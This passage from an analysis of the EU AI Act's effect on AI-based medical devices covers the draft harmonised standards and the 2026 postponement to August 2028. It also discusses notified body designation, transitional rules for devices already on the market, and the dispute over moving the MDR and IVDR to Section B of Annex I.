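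Combining the draft requirements with existing device processes can save work, for example in incident reporting. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 sets deadlines of ten days after a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The company already reports deaths and serious injuries under the MDR, and Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits its additional reports to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. It can keep its existing reporting process and add a way to recognise such breaches.

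A company that combines its procedures must still meet EN 18286's own clauses if it wants the presumption of conformity from that standard. A good ISO 13485 procedure may already meet them, but the company needs to check each clause and record the match.

### How much is already device practice

Most of this is probably not new to device companies, which have managed risks, controlled suppliers and monitored products after sale for years. The MDR also requires manufacturers to show that their software performs well, which is difficult without good data. Notified bodies already ask about training data and labelling, and Team-NB endorsed a detailed questionnaire on AI in devices in 2024. A company that answers those questions well has done much of the work needed to comply with Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act.

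In November 2026, experts at a conference called for a more streamlined European framework for AI in healthcare products, according to *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The July 2026 amendment gives the Commission power to remove some duplicated duties.

The case for the JTC 21 drafts is much stronger for procedures than for evidence. The three device standards do not explicitly require the company to assess discrimination as a harm, keep logs of individual results or test for automation bias. Naderi and colleagues similarly describe EN 18286's additions as a "system-level regulatory evidence layer" and deny that they are extra bureaucracy. BSI has a commercial interest in that argument, but the pneumothorax example gives it some support, because comparing results for men and women could reveal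 a danger to patients that the average does not show.

Manufacturers may find the new evidence especially hard to produce for products already on the market. If hospitals removed patients' sex and age before sharing the X-rays, the company cannot test for differences between sexes or age groups without new data. It can write a missing procedure in a few weeks, but collecting and labelling thousands of new images could take many months. It should therefore start with the data, even though the standards on data and bias are still drafts.

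| Area | What the company can reuse | What it must extend | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | ISO 13485 procedures for documents, staff, complaints and corrections | Checks on suppliers of data and labels; control of model changes | Compliance strategy for each AI Act requirement |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | ISO 14971 process and existing risk file | Test plans and acceptability criteria | Entries for risks to fundamental rights |
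| Data and bias (prEN 18284, prEN 18283) | Clinical test data and existing labelling records | Records of data origin, quality and gaps | Systematic checks for bias, including results by patient group |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1, prEN ISO/IEC 24970) | Version control and problem records under IEC 62304 | Monitoring after sale | Automatic logs of the software's operation |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | Instructions for use under the MDR | Information on accuracy and limitations | Results for specific groups, where appropriate |
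| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | Usability tests | Training material and ways to override the software | Tests for automation bias |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-4, 18229-5, prEN 18281) | Clinical evidence and software tests | Tests on new scanners and in new hospitals | Checks against the new European methods, once final |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Secure development procedures | Analysis of threats to the model and its data | Tests for corrupted training data and manipulated X-rays |

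## The 2026 postponement and what manufacturers can rely on without cited standards

Manufacturers of AI devices have until 2 August 2028 to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, a year longer than the Act originally allowed. The European Parliament and Council added the year through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026. The reasons given in recital 2 are the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply to other kinds of AI, such as recruitment software. The rules now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027.

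### A fixed date, whether or not the standards are ready

According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the Commission had proposed delaying the requirements until the necessary standards, guidance and compliance infrastructure were in place. Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates instead. Article 113 now sets an unconditional date of 2 August 2028 for AI in devices, so the rules will apply even if the Commission cites no further standard by then. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time", but recitals are not binding, and a manufacturer could not use the Commission's lateness as a defence.

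How much the extra year helps depends on when the Commission cites the remaining standards. Manufacturers have more than 21 months to adapt to EN 18286, cited in October 2026. If the Commission cites the risk management standard on 1 July 2027, they will have 13 months to adapt to it. For comparison, the Commission proposed 18 months for manufacturers to move to a new edition of EN ISO 14155, a standard they already knew.

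The notified body also needs part of those 13 months. If assessing a new device takes nine months, the manufacturer has four months to compare its procedures with the standard, fill the gaps and apply. If the assessment takes a year, which is not unusual under the MDR, the manufacturer has one month. A company that plans to launch a device soon after August 2028 will therefore have to do most of the work from drafts of the standard.

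### Proving compliance directly

Without a cited standard, the manufacturer has to prove to its notified body that it meets each requirement. Under Annex IV of the AI Act, its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements and list any other standards and specifications it used.

Justifying the method is usually the hard part. Suppose a company tests diagnostic software on 50 women with the disease and the software misses seven of them. The miss rate is 14%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 26%. A standard could set a minimum size for the test group. Until one does, the company has to choose a size and justify it, and two notified bodies may disagree about whether it is large enough.

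Draft standards are useful because they show what a committee of experts considers a reasonable method, but they give no presumption of conformity and can change before publication. A manufacturer that compares its methods with a draft should record the draft's date and repeat the comparison when the final standard is published. It should check again after the standard is cited, since the Commission can cite a standard with restrictions.

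The notified body can examine this evidence closely under the parts of Annex VII that Article 43(3) applies to devices. It may inspect the training, validation and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the manufacturer's tests are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can request access to the model itself. If it finds that the training data do not meet the requirements, the manufacturer must retrain the model before applying again, which makes the data requirements the riskiest to misinterpret.

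Two shortcuts in the amended Act are of little use to device makers. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Article 43(3) preserves that option only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. The MDR offers no such option. Article 42(3) treats AI systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products under the MDR and IVDR.

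Smaller manufacturers may submit the technical documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission must create and notified bodies must accept. Their systems must still meet the same requirements.

Article 4a, which the July regulation added, already allows manufacturers that provide high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act had a similar rule in Article 10, but it would have started to apply only with the other high-risk requirements. According to recital 9, the legislators wanted providers to be able to use the new rule while they prepare for those requirements. Providers must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

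### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications itself, without CEN and CENELEC. A system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so the specifications are somewhat less voluntary than standards.

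There is no sign that the Commission had adopted any common specifications under the AI Act by early December 2026. Recital 40 includes them among the delayed instruments.

The Commission would have to meet two conditions before adopting common specifications. The first is that the standardisation request has failed, for example because the standards bodies missed the deadline, and this has clearly happened. The second is that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited "within a reasonable period", which is hard to argue while JTC 21 keeps promising its drafts within months. The Commission would also have to write the technical content, and it would face the same disagreements over fundamental rights that have slowed JTC 21. At least until another deadline passes, common specifications are more credible as a threat to JTC 21 than as something manufacturers can plan around.

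### Devices already on the market

Many manufacturers will be able to keep selling their existing products without meeting the new requirements. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a device first sold before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under Recital 39, the first unit sold sets the date for the whole model. If a hospital lawfully receives one unit of a scanner with built-in AI in July 2028, the manufacturer can go on selling the same model for years without further certification under the AI Act, although the MDR continues to apply in full.

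This is easy to apply to scanners but harder to apply to software, which companies update often. The AI Act does not define a significant change in design. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu is surely not one, but retraining the model on new images probably is. The MDR uses a similar phrase in its own transitional rules, and the MDCG has published guidance on it, but the AI Act does not make that guidance apply. A manufacturer should at least keep evidence of when it first placed each version on the market and of its design at that time.

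The rule also gives companies a reason not to improve their old models, because an improved model has to pass the new checks for bias. Some manufacturers may hurry to launch before the deadline.

As an exception, providers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The Act does not specify whether public hospitals count as public authorities for this purpose. Because public hospitals are such important customers in Europe, a manufacturer would be rash to treat its exemption as permanent before the Commission or a court settles this.

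### Which notified bodies may assess the AI

A new device needs a notified body that has the power to assess it under the AI Act as well as the MDR. The July regulation gives existing device notified bodies that power for the time being. The authorities that notified them must already have checked, among other things, that they are independent of manufacturers and have enough staff who understand AI.

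It is unclear how long the power lasts. According to recital 18, it runs for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028, six months before the rules apply to devices. On this reading, a body without its own AI Act designation could assess AI devices only before the assessment becomes mandatory.

Article 43(3) itself contains no end date. It requires the bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that applied on time could argue that it may continue while the authorities consider its application, which is the more natural reading of the article. Operative text also takes precedence over a recital. But the introduction to the new Annex XIV supports the stricter view, because it reserves conformity assessments to bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation".

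A manufacturer would be safest asking its notified body now when it will apply for designation, and for which kinds of AI. Annex XIV divides designations by product law and technology. For software that reads X-rays, the body would need the codes for devices under the MDR (AIP 0111) and for machine learning on images and video (AIH 0204). If too few bodies are designated by August 2028, manufacturers of new devices will have to wait for an assessment, however good their evidence is. A manufacturer whose notified body decides not to apply will have to find another one.

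To speed this up, the regulation allows a single application for designation under both laws, but only where the product law provides for it. For devices, the option therefore depends on the MDR and IVDR.

### Two provisions against duplication

Device makers complained throughout the negotiations that they would have to prove the same things twice. The legislators responded with a power to remove duplicated duties and a plan for combined standards.

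Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) and most of the related obligations (Articles 17 to 25) where a product law in Section A gives equivalent or better protection. These limits may not reduce the overall level of protection. Quality management is an obvious candidate, because the MDR already has detailed rules on it. Automatic logging and checks for discrimination are much weaker candidates, because device law has few corresponding rules.

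Under the final text, these measures are delegated acts, so Parliament and the Council each have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. Some early reports of the political deal described them as implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027. If it uses all its time, they will normally enter into force in November 2027 at the earliest, or in February 2028 after an extension. A manufacturer would then learn which duties it could drop only six to nine months before the deadline, when it should already have done most of the work.

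The combined standards will probably take longer. Article 40(2) now requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product law together. Under recital 21, these documents should build on standards that the Commission has already cited under each law. So far they can do so only for quality management.

The first request under the AI Act dates from May 2023, and the first citation followed 41 months later. If the Commission requested combined standards in January 2027 and the process took as long, the first citation would come in June 2030. Combining finished texts should be quicker than writing new ones, but August 2028 still looks optimistic. Some of the documents may also be guidance that gives no presumption of conformity, since the article requires harmonised standards only "as appropriate".

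Commission guidelines on fitting the AI Act's procedures into existing risk and quality management systems should arrive sooner, as Article 96 sets a deadline of 1 August 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining AI Act and product-law procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for delegated acts limiting duplicated duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans after sale |
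| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for AI Act designation |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

### The dispute over moving devices to Section B

All these provisions assume that the MDR and IVDR stay in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements apply to products directly. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of both device laws, COM(2025) 1023. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the revision would take them out of Section A and leave the AI Act with a very limited role for devices. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, traces the proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules.

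Parliament tried to make the same change more quickly, through the July regulation. On 26 March 2026 it voted by a large majority to move both laws to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council wanted to keep the requirements of both laws in parallel. A first round of final negotiations failed on 28 April, and the deal of 6 May followed the Council's position, moving only machinery to Section B.

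MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* makes the industry's case for the move, arguing that Parliament's version kept the safeguards on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging, and changed only who would check them and how. Notified bodies that already specialise in devices would assess everything in one procedure under the MDR or IVDR. MedTech Europe represents the companies that would save money. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, has a similar interest and also supports the move.

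TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing and certification companies, argues the opposite. Its September 2026 statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, warned of a "Sektor-Exit", an exit of the whole device sector from the AI Act in the shadow of the MDR reform. Its members earn fees from assessments, so they gain from stricter testing, as do the members of the TIC Council, the industry's international association. Health Action International, a non-profit group that campaigns on medicines policy, also opposes the move, though it sells neither devices nor certificates.

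Both sides have a point, because the AI requirements for Section B products vary widely. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to these products directly, and any other AI requirements have to come from the product law. For machinery, the Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. For aviation, it only has to take them "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules. MedTech Europe's claim that the safeguards would survive is convincing if devices follow the machinery model, but TÜV-Verband's warning is more accurate if they follow the aviation model.

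The choice would also determine how useful JTC 21's standards are to device makers. Article 40 does not apply to products in Section B, so EN 18286 and its successors would no longer give devices a presumption of conformity by themselves. The legislators solved this problem for machinery by letting standards cited under the AI Act give a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation. If the MDR had a similar clause, manufacturers could use JTC 21's standards much as they would now. Otherwise, the standards would have roughly the status that EN 62304 has today, as good evidence of the state of the art but with no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC could then add annexes for the MDR and seek a separate citation, which would take more time.

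On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee voted on its position on the revision. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with certain changes. TÜV-Verband responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The committee therefore probably kept the move to Section B in some form.

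The vote does not change the law, because Parliament still has to agree the text with the Council, which rejected the same idea in May. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) reported in July that those talks could begin at the end of the year. According to Medical Device Network, one expert who welcomed Parliament's March vote still expected a "disorderly transition". The timetable makes that likely, because if the talks last through 2027, manufacturers will be preparing for August 2028 under rules that may no longer apply to them by then.

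A manufacturer that stops preparing in the hope of a later date takes a large risk, because the current date stands unless the legislators change it. It can limit the harm from a wrong guess by starting with its test data, which also support the clinical evidence that the MDR requires.
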